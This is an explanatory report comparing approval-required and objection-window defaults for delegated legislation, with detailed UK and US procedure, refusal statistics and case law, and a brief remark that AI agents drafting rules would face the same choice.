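# Approval or objection: which default should govern delegated rules, including rules written by AI agents

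## What is the difference between a rule that needs approval and a rule that stands unless someone objects?

Delegated legislation is law that a legislature lets somebody else write. Parliament or Congress passes an Act that settles the main policy and gives a minister, an agency or a court the power to make further rules under it. These rules bind people as firmly as the Act does, even if no legislator ever voted on their text. The legislature usually keeps some say over them. It can require its own approval before a rule becomes law, or it can let a rule stand unless the legislature objects in time.

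### Why legislatures delegate

Legislators delegate partly because they cannot foresee everything. In a 1909 Australian case, Baxter v Ah Way, Justice O'Connor reasoned that no legislature can provide specifically for every case, so it has to leave it to some authority to decide when and to whom a law applies. The Parliament of Australia's *Delegated legislation, scrutiny and disallowance* quotes him and adds that parliamentary time is scarce, conditions change quickly, and emergencies can require rules sooner than a bill can pass. Delegated rules make up about half of Australian federal law by volume, and in 2021–22 rule-writers made 1,284 that either house could cancel.

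In theory, the legislature decides the policy and delegates the detail. Baroness Smith of Basildon, then Shadow Leader of the House of Lords, told the inquiry behind the UK Parliament's *The Legislative Process* (2018) that delegated rules make sense for "minor, technical and mundane matters", such as the uprating of fees. The Bar Council told the same inquiry that the line between policy and implementation is hard to draw in general. Fees illustrate the difficulty, because ministers also used a delegated rule to raise student fees to £9,000, which was not considered a mundane change at the time. The Lords committee that ran the inquiry concluded that whether a bill contained a delegated power depended on whether Parliament would accept it, not on principle. If that is right, a good deal of real policy is made through delegated rules, so it matters how they are reviewed.

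### What silence means

The reviewer is the person or body with the right to approve a rule or object to it. The two defaults differ in what happens if the reviewer does nothing. Under an approval-required default, the rule has no effect or lapses, while under an objection window, it stands once a fixed period ends.

The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026), a guide for members of the US Congress, uses the same test: "what is the baseline if Congress fails to act?" Britain uses both defaults. Erskine May's *Parliamentary control and scrutiny*, part of the standard manual of UK parliamentary procedure, describes an affirmative procedure, under which a rule has "no effect, or no continuing effect" without Parliament's express approval, and a negative procedure, under which either House may annul a rule within a time limit. In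 the US, *The Judicial And Congressional Response to the Invalidation of the Legislative Veto* (Bolton and Abrams, 1984) quotes a State Department official who sorted the review statutes of his day into these two groups and found that most relied on objection.

In an invented example, an Act lets a transport minister set the yearly fee for a taxi licence. The fee is £80, and the minister writes a rule that raises it to £120. For simplicity, a single chamber reviews the rule and decides by majority vote.

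Suppose first that the members are paying attention. If the rule needs their approval, they read it, ask the minister what the licensing office costs to run, and vote. If the answer satisfies them, drivers pay £120. If not, the fee stays at £80 and the minister can propose a smaller increase. If the rule instead stands unless they object within 40 days, they read it and ask the same question, then vote it down in that time if they dislike the answer or leave it alone if they are content. Under both defaults, the chamber gets whichever of the two fees it prefers.

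Now suppose that a budget crisis fills the timetable and no member considers the fee increase. If the increase needs approval, the fee stays at £80, even if every member would have voted for the change. The Congressional Research Service lists this among the disadvantages of approval procedures, because other priorities can delay or prevent a vote on something that Congress favours in principle. With an objection window, the £120 fee is secure on day 41, even if most members would have rejected it.

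When there is a single reviewer with a settled view, the default matters only for the rules that the reviewer never gets to. The licensing office goes short of money if those rules need approval, while drivers pay a fee that nobody checked if the rules stand unless someone objects. Real reviewers are rarely united. Two houses and a president can all read a rule and still fail to act because they disagree, and then the outcome depends on the default.

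When nobody objects during an objection window, outsiders also can't tell whether the reviewers were content with the rule or never looked at it. The Congressional Review Act of 1996, which gives Congress a period in which to object to agency rules, forbids courts and agencies to infer any intent from Congress's failure to disapprove one (the text is in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*). An approval vote at least leaves a record that somebody voted, though it doesn't show that anybody read the rule.

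### Five features of a review regime

Two regimes with the same default can work very differently. Describing one properly requires five more facts: what triggers the review, how long the review period lasts and which days count towards it, who may approve or object, whether the rule has effect in the meantime, and whether the reviewer can amend it.

Review usually begins when the rule-writer hands over the text. Before a rule can take effect, a US agency must send each house of Congress and the Comptroller General a copy, a short statement about the rule and its proposed effective date. In Australia, the text must reach each house within six sitting days of registration, and the Parliament of Australia's *Guide to procedures* states that a rule that misses this deadline ceases to have effect. A penalty like this matters a great deal when rules stand unless someone objects, because nobody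 can object to a rule they have not heard of. Where rules need approval, a minister who forgets to ask for it has no rule. Many British delegated rules have no step that starts a review. For instance, most orders that bring parts of an Act into force never go before Parliament.

Objection periods often exclude time when the legislature is away. The British period is 40 days, but Erskine May's *Time limits* explains that the count leaves out election periods, breaks between sessions and any stretch when both Houses have adjourned for more than four days. Without those exclusions, the transport minister could submit the taxi fee at the start of a long recess, and the period could end before members returned. Australia counts only sitting days and allows members 15 of them to give notice of an objection. Under the Congressional Review Act, members have 60 days to introduce a resolution against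 a rule, not counting longer adjournments. A draft that needs approval can do without a time limit, and British drafts have none, so they stay pending until Parliament acts.

Objection procedures also differ in how many bodies must act to stop a rule. Either House of the UK Parliament can annul a rule by itself, except that only the Commons can annul rules on taxation. To stop a US agency rule, both houses of Congress must pass a joint resolution and send it to the President, who may veto it. If a rule instead needs approval from both houses, either house can block it by not acting.

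Whether a rule takes effect while legislators can still reject it is a separate choice from the default. According to the UK Parliament's *Made negative*, the most common form of the British negative procedure lets a rule come into force on any date after the minister lays it before Parliament, so taxi drivers could be paying £120 while members can still object. Ministers have undertaken to leave 21 days between laying a rule and bringing it into force wherever possible, but that is a convention. In the United States, a major rule, usually one with an economic effect above 100 million dollars a year, must normally wait 60 days, while lesser rules need not. The President can lift the wait by executive order, for example in an emergency or on grounds of national security.

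If an objection comes after a rule has taken effect, the law has to settle whether the rule counted in the meantime. American law treats a rule that Congress disapproves after it has taken effect as though it had never taken effect. In Australia, a cancelled rule loses its effect only from the moment of cancellation, according to the Parliament of Australia's *No. 19*, a guide to disallowance (the power of either house to cancel a rule). If the cancelled rule had raised a charge by £40, a driver who had already paid £120 would seem to have a decent claim to the £40 under the American approach and a much weaker one under the Australian.

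The reviewer usually cannot amend a rule. The Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation*, an explainer from a British think tank, notes that Parliament can change a delegated rule only in the rare cases where the parent Act allows it. The Congressional Review Act prescribes the wording of the resolution, leaving blanks only for the agency and the rule. Australia's houses can cancel part of a rule, which is a crude way to amend it. A chamber that would choose £100 therefore has to pick between £80 and £120, and a minister who knows this can ask for more than the chamber would have chosen. This is true under both defaults. It also matters how soon a rejected rule can be tried again. An Australian rule-writer cannot remake a cancelled rule in substance for six months without permission from the house that cancelled it, whereas a British minister who loses a vote can return with a revised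 version.

### Between the two ends

Many arrangements mix the two defaults. The table runs roughly from the strongest demand for approval to no review at all.

| Arrangement | While the reviewer considers the rule | If the reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| UK draft affirmative | No effect | It never takes effect |
| UK made affirmative, common form | Full effect | It lapses, usually after 28 or 40 days |
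| UK urgent remedial order | Full effect | It lapses after 120 days |
| Australian rule, after a member gives notice of objection | Usually in effect | It falls after 15 sitting days |
| US major rule | Normally no effect for 60 days | It takes effect |
| UK made negative | May be in effect | It stands |
| UK rule with no procedure | Full effect from its start date | Nothing changes |

In the common form of the made affirmative procedure, described in the UK Parliament's *Made affirmative*, the minister signs the rule into law at once, and Parliament must approve it within a set period for it to stay in force. British ministers made the coronavirus lockdown regulations for England and Wales this way. If the taxi fee were set this way with a 40-day limit, drivers would pay £120 from the first day, and the fee would return to £80 if Parliament did not approve it in time. Urgent remedial orders,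 which ministers use to amend legislation that is incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, work the same way, but the UK Parliament gives them a longer limit of 120 days.

In Australia, the default reverses once a member objects. A rule stands if no member gives notice of a motion to cancel it. Once one member does, the house has 15 sitting days to deal with the motion, and if it does nothing, the rule falls. A single senator can therefore turn an objection period into something close to an approval requirement. The Parliament of Australia traces this provision to the 1930s, when a member, Maurice Blackburn, pointed out how easily a motion to cancel a rule could be bypassed. Until then, a government that controlled the timetable could keep a rule in force by avoiding a vote on the motion.

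Congress has sometimes combined the two defaults in the opposite way. Some statutes that make an executive action wait through an objection period also let Congress end the wait early by quickly approving the action, which suits a proposal that nobody opposes.

An expiry clause, or sunset clause, delays the reviewer's decision until a rule is due to end. In the form that the Congressional Research Service describes, the clause ends the delegated power itself after a set period, however the agency has used it, unless Congress renews it. The UK House of Lords Constitution Committee expects such clauses in bills that a government rushes through Parliament (*Legislative standards of the Constitution Committee*, 2025). A legislature could also attach one to a single rule. The £120 fee might run for three years and then end unless the chamber votes to keep it, which amounts to an approval-required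 default with a three-year delay. If the minister could renew the fee alone, the clause would do little more than remind the minister to review it.

### Close reading and the courts

A rule that needs approval does not necessarily get closer scrutiny than one that stands unless someone objects, though legislatures try to arrange it that way. In general, more significant rules should get closer scrutiny. In 1973 a UK parliamentary committee suggested judging a rule's significance by whether the power behind it substantially affects an Act, allows taxation or has some other special importance, such as creating serious criminal offences. But requiring a vote does not oblige anyone to read the rule. A House of Lords committee warned in 2018 that where no amendment is possible and defeat is not a genuine risk, Parliament does "little more than rubber-stamping", according to the UK Parliament.

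Rules that stand unless someone objects can also receive careful scrutiny. A committee of the Australian Senate checks every rule that the Senate could cancel against a set of principles, such as whether it respects personal rights and stays within its parent Act, but does not judge the merits of the policy. When the committee finds a problem, its chair commonly gives notice of a motion to cancel the rule, then withdraws the notice once the minister has explained the rule or promised to change it. Such a committee might examine the taxi fee more closely than would a chamber that approves forty rules in an afternoon.

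Courts check whether a delegated rule is lawful. According to a paper on the website of the Canadian Institute for the Administration of Justice (CIAJ), people can challenge a British delegated rule, unlike an Act, as irrational or as outside the power that Parliament gave. US courts can set aside an agency rule that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's authority or skips a required procedure. If the Act allowed the transport minister to recover only the cost of licensing, a driver could challenge the £120 fee in court whether the chamber had ignored it or, in Britain, voted for it. But a judge who finds that the minister had the power will leave it to the reviewer to decide whether £100 would have been wiser.

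The same choice arises when a group of AI agents writes the rules, because software can draft binding rules for other agents or for people far faster than any person can read them. If each rule needed approval, most would wait in a queue, and if rules stood unless someone objected, most would stand without anyone having read them.

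## How does the UK affirmative procedure work, and how often does Parliament refuse?

Most British delegated rules are statutory instruments, and those under the affirmative procedure need a vote of approval, normally from both Houses. Ministers bring well over a hundred affirmative instruments to Parliament in a typical year, and neither House is known to have refused one since 2015.

### From draft to signature

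Suppose the Act behind the taxi fee requires the affirmative procedure. The minister first lays the £120 rule before both Houses as a draft, which has no legal force. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, with members from both Houses, then checks whether the Act allows the rule and whether the drafting is sound. The Lords' Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee examines the policy. The Commons had no committee that did this when the UK Parliament inquiry into delegated powers reported in 2018.

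The minister also tables a motion to approve the draft. Without that motion neither House can debate it, according to UK Parliament's *Question on motion to approve the instrument put (House of Commons)*. The Commons debate is usually in a delegated legislation committee, a group of 16 to 18 MPs formed for that one instrument. According to Matthew England's *Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24* (2024), a tracker from the Hansard Society (a British body that researches Parliament), the party whips effectively choose the members. The government effectively decides whether the debate happens in a committee or in the main chamber. In the first six months of the 2023–24 session, committees debated 154 instruments and the chamber debated six.

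The committee cannot stop the instrument. It votes on a motion that it "has considered" the instrument, and UK Parliament's *Motion to consider the instrument approved (House of Commons)* explains that the instrument proceeds even if the committee rejects that motion. If every member thought £120 was too much and voted against the motion, the instrument would still go to the floor of the House.

The whole House then decides whether to approve the draft, without further debate. The chair can put several drafts to the House at once. On 28 April 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 28th April 2026* (2026), the Deputy Speaker put five approval motions together. One draft exempted people from income tax for the Commonwealth Games in Glasgow, and another amended chemical safety law. MPs who had not sat on the committees were asked a single question covering both.

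The Lords debates the draft in its chamber or in Grand Committee, which meets in a separate room and is open to any member of the House. A hostile vote in Grand Committee doesn't stop an instrument. The House itself then votes, usually as a formality. The government doesn't control the Lords timetable, and the Lords chamber debated 37 instruments in the period when the Commons chamber debated six. Tax instruments don't go to the Lords.

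Once both Houses have approved the draft, the minister signs it and it becomes law. Until then, the minister can withdraw it, change it and lay it again.

Neither House can amend the text, except in a few cases such as orders under the Census Act 1920. Lord Hope of Craighead told the 2018 inquiry that this made many of the debates "empty shadowboxing". David Lidington, then a minister, replied that a power to amend would blur the line between Acts and delegated rules, and the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee worried it would use up the time delegation is supposed to save. The Lords has since passed a private member's bill that would allow conditional amendments. It reached the Commons in July 2025, according to Westminster Brief's *Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill [HL]*, but the entry lists no second reading there.

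### Variants

The coronavirus lockdown regulations used the made affirmative procedure, in which the minister signs first and Parliament votes afterwards. Days when both Houses are away don't count towards the deadline for approval, so a lockdown rule could bind people for well over a month before Parliament had to vote on it. If Parliament then refused, the rule would end, but people would already have spent weeks at home and shops would already have lost trade.

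During the pandemic, ministers also frequently brought instruments into force before laying them, so some rules applied to the public before Parliament had formally received the text. Vangimalla and West (2022) point out in *Living on a prayer (motion)*, a Hansard Society analysis, that ministers restricted international travel under the negative procedure, which doesn't require Parliament's approval. Outside emergencies the made affirmative procedure is rare, and ministers laid only seven such instruments in the first six months of the 2023–24 session. In a rarer and stricter version, the minister signs the instrument but it can't come into force until Parliament approves it.

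The super-affirmative procedure adds a round of scrutiny before the ordinary affirmative procedure. Erskine May traces the model to an Act of 1994. The minister publishes a proposal, committees examine it and may recommend changes, and the minister then lays a draft for approval. This is the closest Parliament normally comes to amending a delegated rule, because a committee can ask for a change, such as a £100 fee, while the minister still has time to agree. The extra round takes time, and the Law Society of Scotland told the 2018 inquiry that the enhanced procedures could undermine the speed and flexibility that delegation is meant to provide. Ministers laid five instruments under procedures of this kind in those six months.

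Two other variants switch rules between the approval and objection defaults. Some Acts require approval only the first time a minister uses a power, and later rules under it stand unless somebody objects. The Lords Constitution Committee, which ran the 2018 inquiry, disliked this because the second use of a power may be more drastic than the first. Under the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, a committee in each House could review rules that ministers proposed to make under the negative procedure and recommend approval votes for those that deserved them. By mid-November 2018 the committee in the Lords had recommended this for 6 of 61 proposals and the one in the Commons for 11 of 68, largely the same ones. Ministers had rejected none of the recommendations by then, though the Act let them do so if they explained why.

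### How often Parliament refuses

Most instruments that Parliament can reject come under the negative procedure. In 2016–17, the last complete session for which this report has a full official breakdown, UK Parliament's *Sessional Returns* list 166 affirmative instruments and 537 negative ones. MPs tabled motions to annul, known as prayers, against 21 of the negative instruments, and a committee debated five. By 8 May 2024, six months into the 2023–24 session, ministers had laid 136 draft affirmatives and either 270 or 291 made negatives. Matthew England gives both figures for the negatives, and the higher one fits his total of 459 better.

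No official list of rejections is complete. A government answer in Hansard (2002), the record of parliamentary proceedings, lists the cases since 1945 that clerks could find, with a warning that there may be others. *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process* (Fox and Fowler, 2021) includes four Commons annulments in 1951 that the answer leaves out, but omits several later cases that the answer includes. The table combines these two sources with the Cabinet Office's *Strathclyde Review* (2015), which provides the later Lords cases.

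| House | Date | Instrument | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons | 1951 | Four instruments | Negative |
| Commons | 11 November 1953 | Miscellaneous Control (Revocation) Order | Negative |
| Commons | 26 November 1956 | Solicitors' Remuneration Order | Motion to disallow |
| Commons | 12 November 1969 | Four draft Parliamentary Constituencies Orders | Affirmative, on the government's own motion |
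| Commons | 18 March 1970 | London Authorities (Transfer of Housing Estates, etc.) Order | Negative |
| Commons | 30 June 1975 | Planning order for Glenrothes new town | Negative, on the government's own motion |
| Commons | 5 November 1975 | Road Vehicles Lighting (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations | Negative, on the government's own motion |
| Commons | 25 February 1977 | Boundaries order for Lothian and Strathclyde | Negative |
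| Commons | 24 July 1978 | Draft Dock Labour Scheme | Affirmative |
| Commons | 23 November 1978 | Draft order under the Children and Young Persons Act 1969 | Motion that the order be not made |
| Commons | 24 October 1979 | Paraffin (Maximum Retail Price) (Revocation) Order | Negative |
| Commons | 24 July 1996 | Draft Central Railway Order | Approval motion under the Transport and Works Act 1992 |
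| Lords | 1968 | Southern Rhodesia (United Nations Sanctions) Order | Affirmative |
| Lords | 2000 | Greater London Authority (Election Expenses) Order | Affirmative |
| Lords | 22 February 2000 | Greater London Authority Elections Rules | Negative |
| Lords | 2007 | Draft order on the location of casinos | Affirmative |
| Lords | 2012 | Draft order on legal aid | Affirmative |
| Lords | 26 October 2015 | Draft Tax Credits Regulations | Affirmative, by declining to consider the draft |

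The table leaves out two votes against immigration rules, which are not statutory instruments, and a 1954 motion that the Speaker refused to put because the copy of the regulations was defective. It lists six Commons refusals under an approval procedure, four of which the government asked for. One of the other two was the Dock Labour Scheme, which the Commons refused when the Labour government had no majority. The Lords has refused five affirmative instruments, counting the one on tax credits.

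The usual figure for the refusal rate, about one in 10,000, comes from a 2014 Hansard Society study, and the 2018 inquiry repeated it. The study counted 16 rejections among more than 169,000 instruments since 1950. This makes refusal look rarer than it is, because the total includes instruments that neither House has the power to reject. Between the early 1990s and 2015, ministers made 3,000 to 3,500 instruments a year, and only about 1,200 of those came under parliamentary scrutiny. If the proportion was similar in earlier decades, the rate among instruments that Parliament could have rejected is closer to one in 4,000. The count of 16 may also be low, since the table lists 23 rejections up to 2014, which would make the rate about one in 2,700.

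No total for affirmative instruments alone goes back to 1945, so a long-run refusal rate can't be calculated. Parliament's online records allow a recent one. They seem to begin around the end of 2017, judging by their earliest withdrawals. UK Parliament's *Instrument approved (House of Commons)* listed 2,138 approvals by late 2026. The list of refusals, UK Parliament's *Instrument rejected (House of Commons)*, was empty in March 2026. By late 2026 the Commons had voted on 2,140 approval motions, two more than the number of approvals. Even if those two motions were defeated, the refusal rate would be below one in a thousand.

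UK Parliament's *Instrument approved (House of Lords)* lists 1,962 approvals in the Lords, while its record of refused drafts, *Draft affirmative Instrument rejected*, had no entries in December 2025. Between December 2018 and January 2026, members of the Lords tabled 16 "fatal" motions, which would stop a draft from becoming law, against 14 drafts, according to UK Parliament's *Motion to stop the instrument becoming law tabled (House of Lords)*. The House had voted down nine of these motions by July 2025. On 4 February 2026 it defeated another, against regulations on protests at key national infrastructure, by 295 votes to 62, according to Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2026).

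### How long the debates last

Debate before a vote might be worth having even if Parliament nearly always says yes. Vangimalla and West measured every debate on delegated legislation in the 2019–21 session. The median debate on an affirmative instrument lasted 20 minutes in the Commons and 46 in the Lords, compared with 70 and 76 minutes for made negative instruments. The Commons finished 37 of its affirmative debates in ten minutes or less, while its shortest debate on a negative instrument lasted about 25 minutes.

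Vangimalla and West suggest that members may scrutinise an instrument more meaningfully when they choose to debate it than when the procedure obliges them to. That seems right, but the two groups of debates are selected differently. Every affirmative instrument gets a debate by default, including those of little interest, whereas a negative instrument gets one only if somebody objects strongly enough to ask and then finds the time. Debates on negative instruments would therefore probably be longer even if members took both kinds equally seriously. Debate length is also a rough measure of scrutiny, as Vangimalla and West acknowledge.

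The medians also leave out the negative instruments that nobody debated, which is nearly all of them. Ministers laid 904 made negative instruments in that session, of which the Commons debated eight and the Lords 16. Eight Commons debates of about 70 minutes each average less than 40 seconds per instrument across all 904. An MP who cares about the taxi fee would do better with a 70-minute debate than a 20-minute one, but under the negative procedure by far the most likely outcome is no debate.

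Asking for a debate doesn't guarantee one either. MPs tabled prayers against 13 instruments in that session, but only eight got a debate, five of them after the 40-day period had run out. Fox and Fowler blame the government's control of Commons time. Keir Starmer, then Leader of the Opposition, prayed against 11 instruments and got debates on seven. The affirmative procedure solves this problem because a minister who wants the rule has to find time for the vote.

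### Why refusal is rare

A government usually has a majority in the Commons, and its MPs rarely want to embarrass it over a delegated rule. The committee stage makes rebellion harder because the whips effectively pick the committee, which can't block the rule, and the later vote that could block it is held without a debate. A member who changed their mind during the committee's discussion would have to persuade colleagues who hadn't heard it.

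Parliament's inability to amend drafts also protects them, since many members who would prefer a £100 taxi fee would still take £120 over £80, particularly if the licensing office is short of money. Baroness Smith of Basildon told the 2018 inquiry that Parliament had "a veto or there is nothing at all". The minister can try again after a veto, though, so it is less drastic than that makes it sound. The committee urged governments to stop treating a defeat as momentous. If ministers took that advice, Parliament could use refusal as a slow way to amend a draft.

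In the Lords, where governments often lack a majority, statutory instruments survive largely because of a convention. Since 1968, members have broadly accepted that the House should rarely or never reject them, because the elected Commons ought to prevail. Members have never agreed on exactly what the convention requires, and some never accepted it at all. A joint committee of both Houses concluded in 2006 that the Lords should not regularly reject instruments but might in exceptional circumstances, for instance when an instrument contained provisions that belong in an Act. Between 1955 and 2014, the Lords voted on more than fifty fatal motions, and the members who forced those votes could usually expect to lose.

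The convention came under most strain over tax credits, payments that topped up the incomes of working people and families. In 2015 the government laid draft regulations that would start reducing the payments at a lower income and reduce them faster as income rose. The cuts were central to its budget. The Commons approved the draft by 325 votes to 290 on 15 September. In the Lords on 26 October, a proposal to refuse the draft outright lost by 310 votes to 99. But the House voted by 307 to 277 not to consider the draft until the government responded to an outside analysis of its effects, and by 289 to 272 to also require a scheme protecting existing claimants for at least three years. The government delayed the cuts and later abandoned them.

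Because the regulations needed approval, a vote to postpone them was enough to keep them from becoming law. Under the negative procedure, a motion asking for more analysis would have had no legal effect, and opponents would have needed a majority for annulment. Only 99 members voted for outright refusal, although more might have done so if they had not had the option to postpone. An approval requirement therefore lets reviewers who are not ready to approve a rule hold it up without rejecting it.

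The Prime Minister asked Lord Strathclyde, a former Leader of the Lords, to review the system. The Cabinet Office published his report that December, with three options. Parliament could remove the Lords from the process altogether, the Lords could write down limits on its own veto, or a new Act could let the Lords send an instrument back and the Commons override it with a second vote. Strathclyde recommended the third. He thought the first would weaken scrutiny and the second would not last, since a later vote could set it aside. His scheme would also have treated a conditional or postponed approval, which the Lords had used on tax credits, as a refusal that the Commons could override.

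The Lords Constitution Committee objected that the government had asked Strathclyde the wrong question. It thought the real problem was the poor state of delegated legislation, but the review had treated the problem as a contest between the Houses. The Lords still has its veto. UK Parliament's *Draft affirmative* describes a procedure under which drafts need approval in Parliament before they are signed, with an exception only for tax.

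The Lords would plausibly use a weaker veto more often. It hesitates to kill a rule the Commons has approved, but it might freely use a power to make the Commons think again. In 2000, a royal commission under Lord Wakeham proposed letting the Commons override the Lords' veto. It claimed that this would strengthen the second chamber's influence, because ministers and MPs would have to take its concerns seriously. Strathclyde doubted that his version would lead to many more rejections. Neither proposal has been tried, so it is hard to know who was right.

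### Whether the procedure works before the vote

Defenders of the affirmative procedure can reply that the refusal rate is a poor measure of whether it works. A minister who knows that both Houses must vote has to explain the rule in public, will drop or repair a draft that runs into trouble, and will avoid writing a bad one. If this worked perfectly, Parliament would never need to refuse a draft. The low refusal rate is therefore consistent both with a procedure that works and with one in which Parliament approves whatever it is given, so the case for the procedure has to rest on what happens to drafts before the vote.

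Ministers withdraw drafts much more often than Parliament refuses them. In 2016–17 they withdrew 11 of the 160 affirmative drafts they laid (about 7%) but only two of 537 negative instruments. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because a minister who finds a mistake in a rule that is already law normally replaces it with a second instrument, which doesn't count as a withdrawal. By late 2026, UK Parliament's *Instrument withdrawn from the House of Commons (House of Commons)* had 149 entries, a few of them for negative drafts, or about one withdrawal for every 14 approvals.

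Ministers appear to withdraw most instruments to correct them rather than abandon them. They withdrew seven in the first six months of 2023–24 and laid six of them again. They also re-laid the three drafts they withdrew in May and June 2026. All three titles appear among the drafts before Parliament that June, dated no more than three weeks after the withdrawal. Ministers withdrew a draft on the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit arrangements for Northern Ireland, on 13 July 2026, and the Lords approved regulations with the same title on 15 September.

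UK Parliament's *Draft affirmative Instrument withdrawn from the House of Commons* lists 135 withdrawals up to December 2025, and 35 of them fall between December 2018 and April 2019, when departments were rushing to rewrite EU law before Brexit. Ministers withdrew drafts of one set of nutrition regulations twice in two weeks. This timing also suggests that members of Parliament forced few of these withdrawals and that hurried drafting is a better explanation.

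A few withdrawals may reflect a change of plan. In January 2019, ministers withdrew a draft on moving existing claimants to Universal Credit, a merged welfare benefit. The title of a later draft described a "Managed Migration Pilot", which suggests that the plan had changed. The approval requirement gave critics time to press for a change while the rule had no legal force. But the list doesn't give reasons, so we can't tell how many withdrawals came from pressure in Parliament, a change of minister or an error such as a wrong cross-reference. No list records the drafts that ministers decided not to lay before Parliament.

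The best evidence for an effect before the vote concerns technical quality. *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments*, published by the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments in April 2026, covers the 2024–26 session. The committee examined 1,324 instruments in that session and reported 138 to Parliament, mostly for poor drafting or for failing to follow proper legislative practice. Only one of the 138 was a draft affirmative, although at the usual rate of approvals the session must have included a few hundred. The committee explains that departments routinely send affirmative drafts to its lawyers before laying them, so departments can fix problems early.

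The lawyers don't consider whether a policy is wise, so a clear and lawful rule setting the taxi fee far too high would pass their check. The check also doesn't need an approval vote. Departments could send negative instruments to the same lawyers before ministers sign them, if the committee had enough staff to read several hundred more a year.

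## How do report-and-wait provisions work, and how often do they stop a rule?

A report-and-wait provision requires an official to tell Congress about a proposed action and then wait a set time before taking it. If Congress does nothing, the action goes ahead. To stop it, Congress has to pass a law, which needs either the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. Under the best-known such scheme, the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress has overturned 43 agency actions, while agencies have submitted perhaps 100,000 rules. Nearly all of the 43 dated from a previous administration.

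### The legislative veto

For about fifty years Congress had an easier way to object. A legislative veto allowed one house, both houses or even a single committee to cancel an executive action by a vote, and the President had no say. The Congressional Research Service traces it to a 1932 law under which either house could reject President Hoover's plans for reorganising the government. Hoover had offered this himself in exchange for the power to reorganise. By the early 1980s hundreds of statutes contained a legislative veto. If Congress had delegated the taxi fee on these terms, one house acting alone could have restored the old figure, much as either House of the UK Parliament can annul a rule under the negative procedure.

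The case that ended this began with the deportation of Jagdish Rai Chadha, who came to the United States on a student visa in 1966 and stayed after it expired in 1972. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, finding that he was of good character and would suffer extreme hardship. The law let either house of Congress overturn a suspension, and the House of Representatives overturned his and five others without a debate or a recorded vote. In INS v. Chadha (1983), the Supreme Court held that the House could not do this because its vote changed the legal rights of someone outside Congress. That made the vote legislation, which the Constitution requires to pass both houses and go to the President. Two weeks later, the Court affirmed a ruling against a law that let the two houses together veto Federal Trade Commission rules, because that veto also bypassed the President.

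Justice White dissented. He thought Congress would now have to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and handing its law-making to agencies. He also pointed out that agency rules have the force of law without passing either house. That seems a fair complaint, because the decision left agencies able to make a rule much more easily than Congress can cancel it.

The executive also kept the powers that had been subject to a veto, because courts have generally struck only the veto from a statute. Yet the veto was often part of the bargain under which Congress granted the power. Justice Rehnquist, also dissenting in Chadha, doubted that Congress would have let the executive suspend deportations without keeping a veto.

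Congress continues to write legislative vetoes anyway, and one survey counted nearly 1,000 new ones between the decision and the end of 2013. Agencies may obey them, particularly when the committee with the veto also controls their budget, but a President can ignore them. In June 2026 both houses used the War Powers Resolution of 1973 to pass a resolution directing President Trump to stop military action against Iran. He had no chance to veto it. The White House called it "not constitutional and thus not binding", according to the Hindustan Times' *What a Democratic Congress can and cannot do about Trump's war, tariffs*.

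### Why the waiting period survived

The Supreme Court approved of report-and-wait provisions long before Chadha. In Sibbach v. Wilson (1941), it upheld a new federal rule of civil procedure that let judges order medical examinations of people suing over their injuries. The majority noted that Congress had received the rules before they took effect and had not acted against them, which suggested that they did not conflict with its policy. The Congressional Review Act now bars that inference for agency rules.

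In footnote 9 of Chadha, the Court distinguished the statute in Sibbach from a legislative veto. Under that statute, Congress could review the court rules before they took effect and pass a law against any it disliked, but neither house could cancel a rule by itself. The waiting period had already passed both houses and gone to the President as part of the statute, and it applied to every rule without a further vote.

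A plain report-and-wait provision raises no apparent constitutional problem, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress can set the length of the wait and allow some action in the meantime. For instance, a President who asks Congress to cancel spending can sometimes withhold the money while Congress considers the request.

Waits that extend automatically are less legally secure. One statute makes the executive wait 30 days after reporting. If both houses pass a disapproval in that time, the wait continues while the President decides whether to sign it, and if he vetoes it, the wait continues so that Congress can try to override him. Without these extensions, the executive could go ahead before the President had decided. Opponents can object that Congress is prolonging a legal restriction by its own vote, which is close to what the Supreme Court condemned in Chadha. The reply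 is that the extension is short and only gives the procedure that Chadha requires time to finish. The reply seems stronger, but the Court has never ruled on the question.

### Delays that somebody can choose to impose

Lower courts have been more suspicious when Congress or its agents can decide which actions to delay. In 1986 Congress handed Washington's two airports to a new regional authority and gave a Board of Review, made up of nine members of Congress, a veto over the authority's decisions. The Supreme Court struck down the veto in 1991, and Congress replaced it with a power to make recommendations. If the authority rejected a recommendation, it had to explain why to Congress and wait 60 days while Congress considered the matter.

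In Hechinger v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority (1994), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the new version as well. The judges gave most weight to the fact that the board was free to let a plan proceed or delay it. Although Congress could no longer use the board to forbid a new runway, the board could still delay one.

Two other appeals courts had already upheld a delay in government contracting. A company that loses a federal contract can protest to the Comptroller General, an official who answers to Congress. The agency generally has to stop work on the contract until he decides the protest, and the law originally gave him 90 working days to do so. In Ameron v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (1986) and Lear Siegler v. Lehman (1988), the judges accepted this delay because it was limited, and because the agency could override it in urgent cases and did not have to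 follow the Comptroller General's advice. The Hechinger court distinguished these cases because the airport board chose when to start its own delay, while the contracting delay starts only when a losing bidder protests, and because the airport authority could not override the board.

If Hechinger is right, Congress can delay every rule, but it can't easily let a few members delay only the rules they find suspicious. The Australian system, in which one senator's notice can cause a rule to lapse unless the Senate deals with it, would be unlikely to survive in an American court. That is a loss for busy reviewers, who would benefit more from delaying the few rules worth reading than from delaying all of them.

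### Court rules and sentencing guidelines

The Supreme Court makes the procedural rules for federal courts, using drafts from committees of judges and lawyers. Under 28 U.S.C. 2074(a), it must send a new rule to Congress by 1 May of the year in which the rule is to take effect. The rule can take effect from 1 December unless Congress passes a law to the contrary, so Congress has at least seven months to act.

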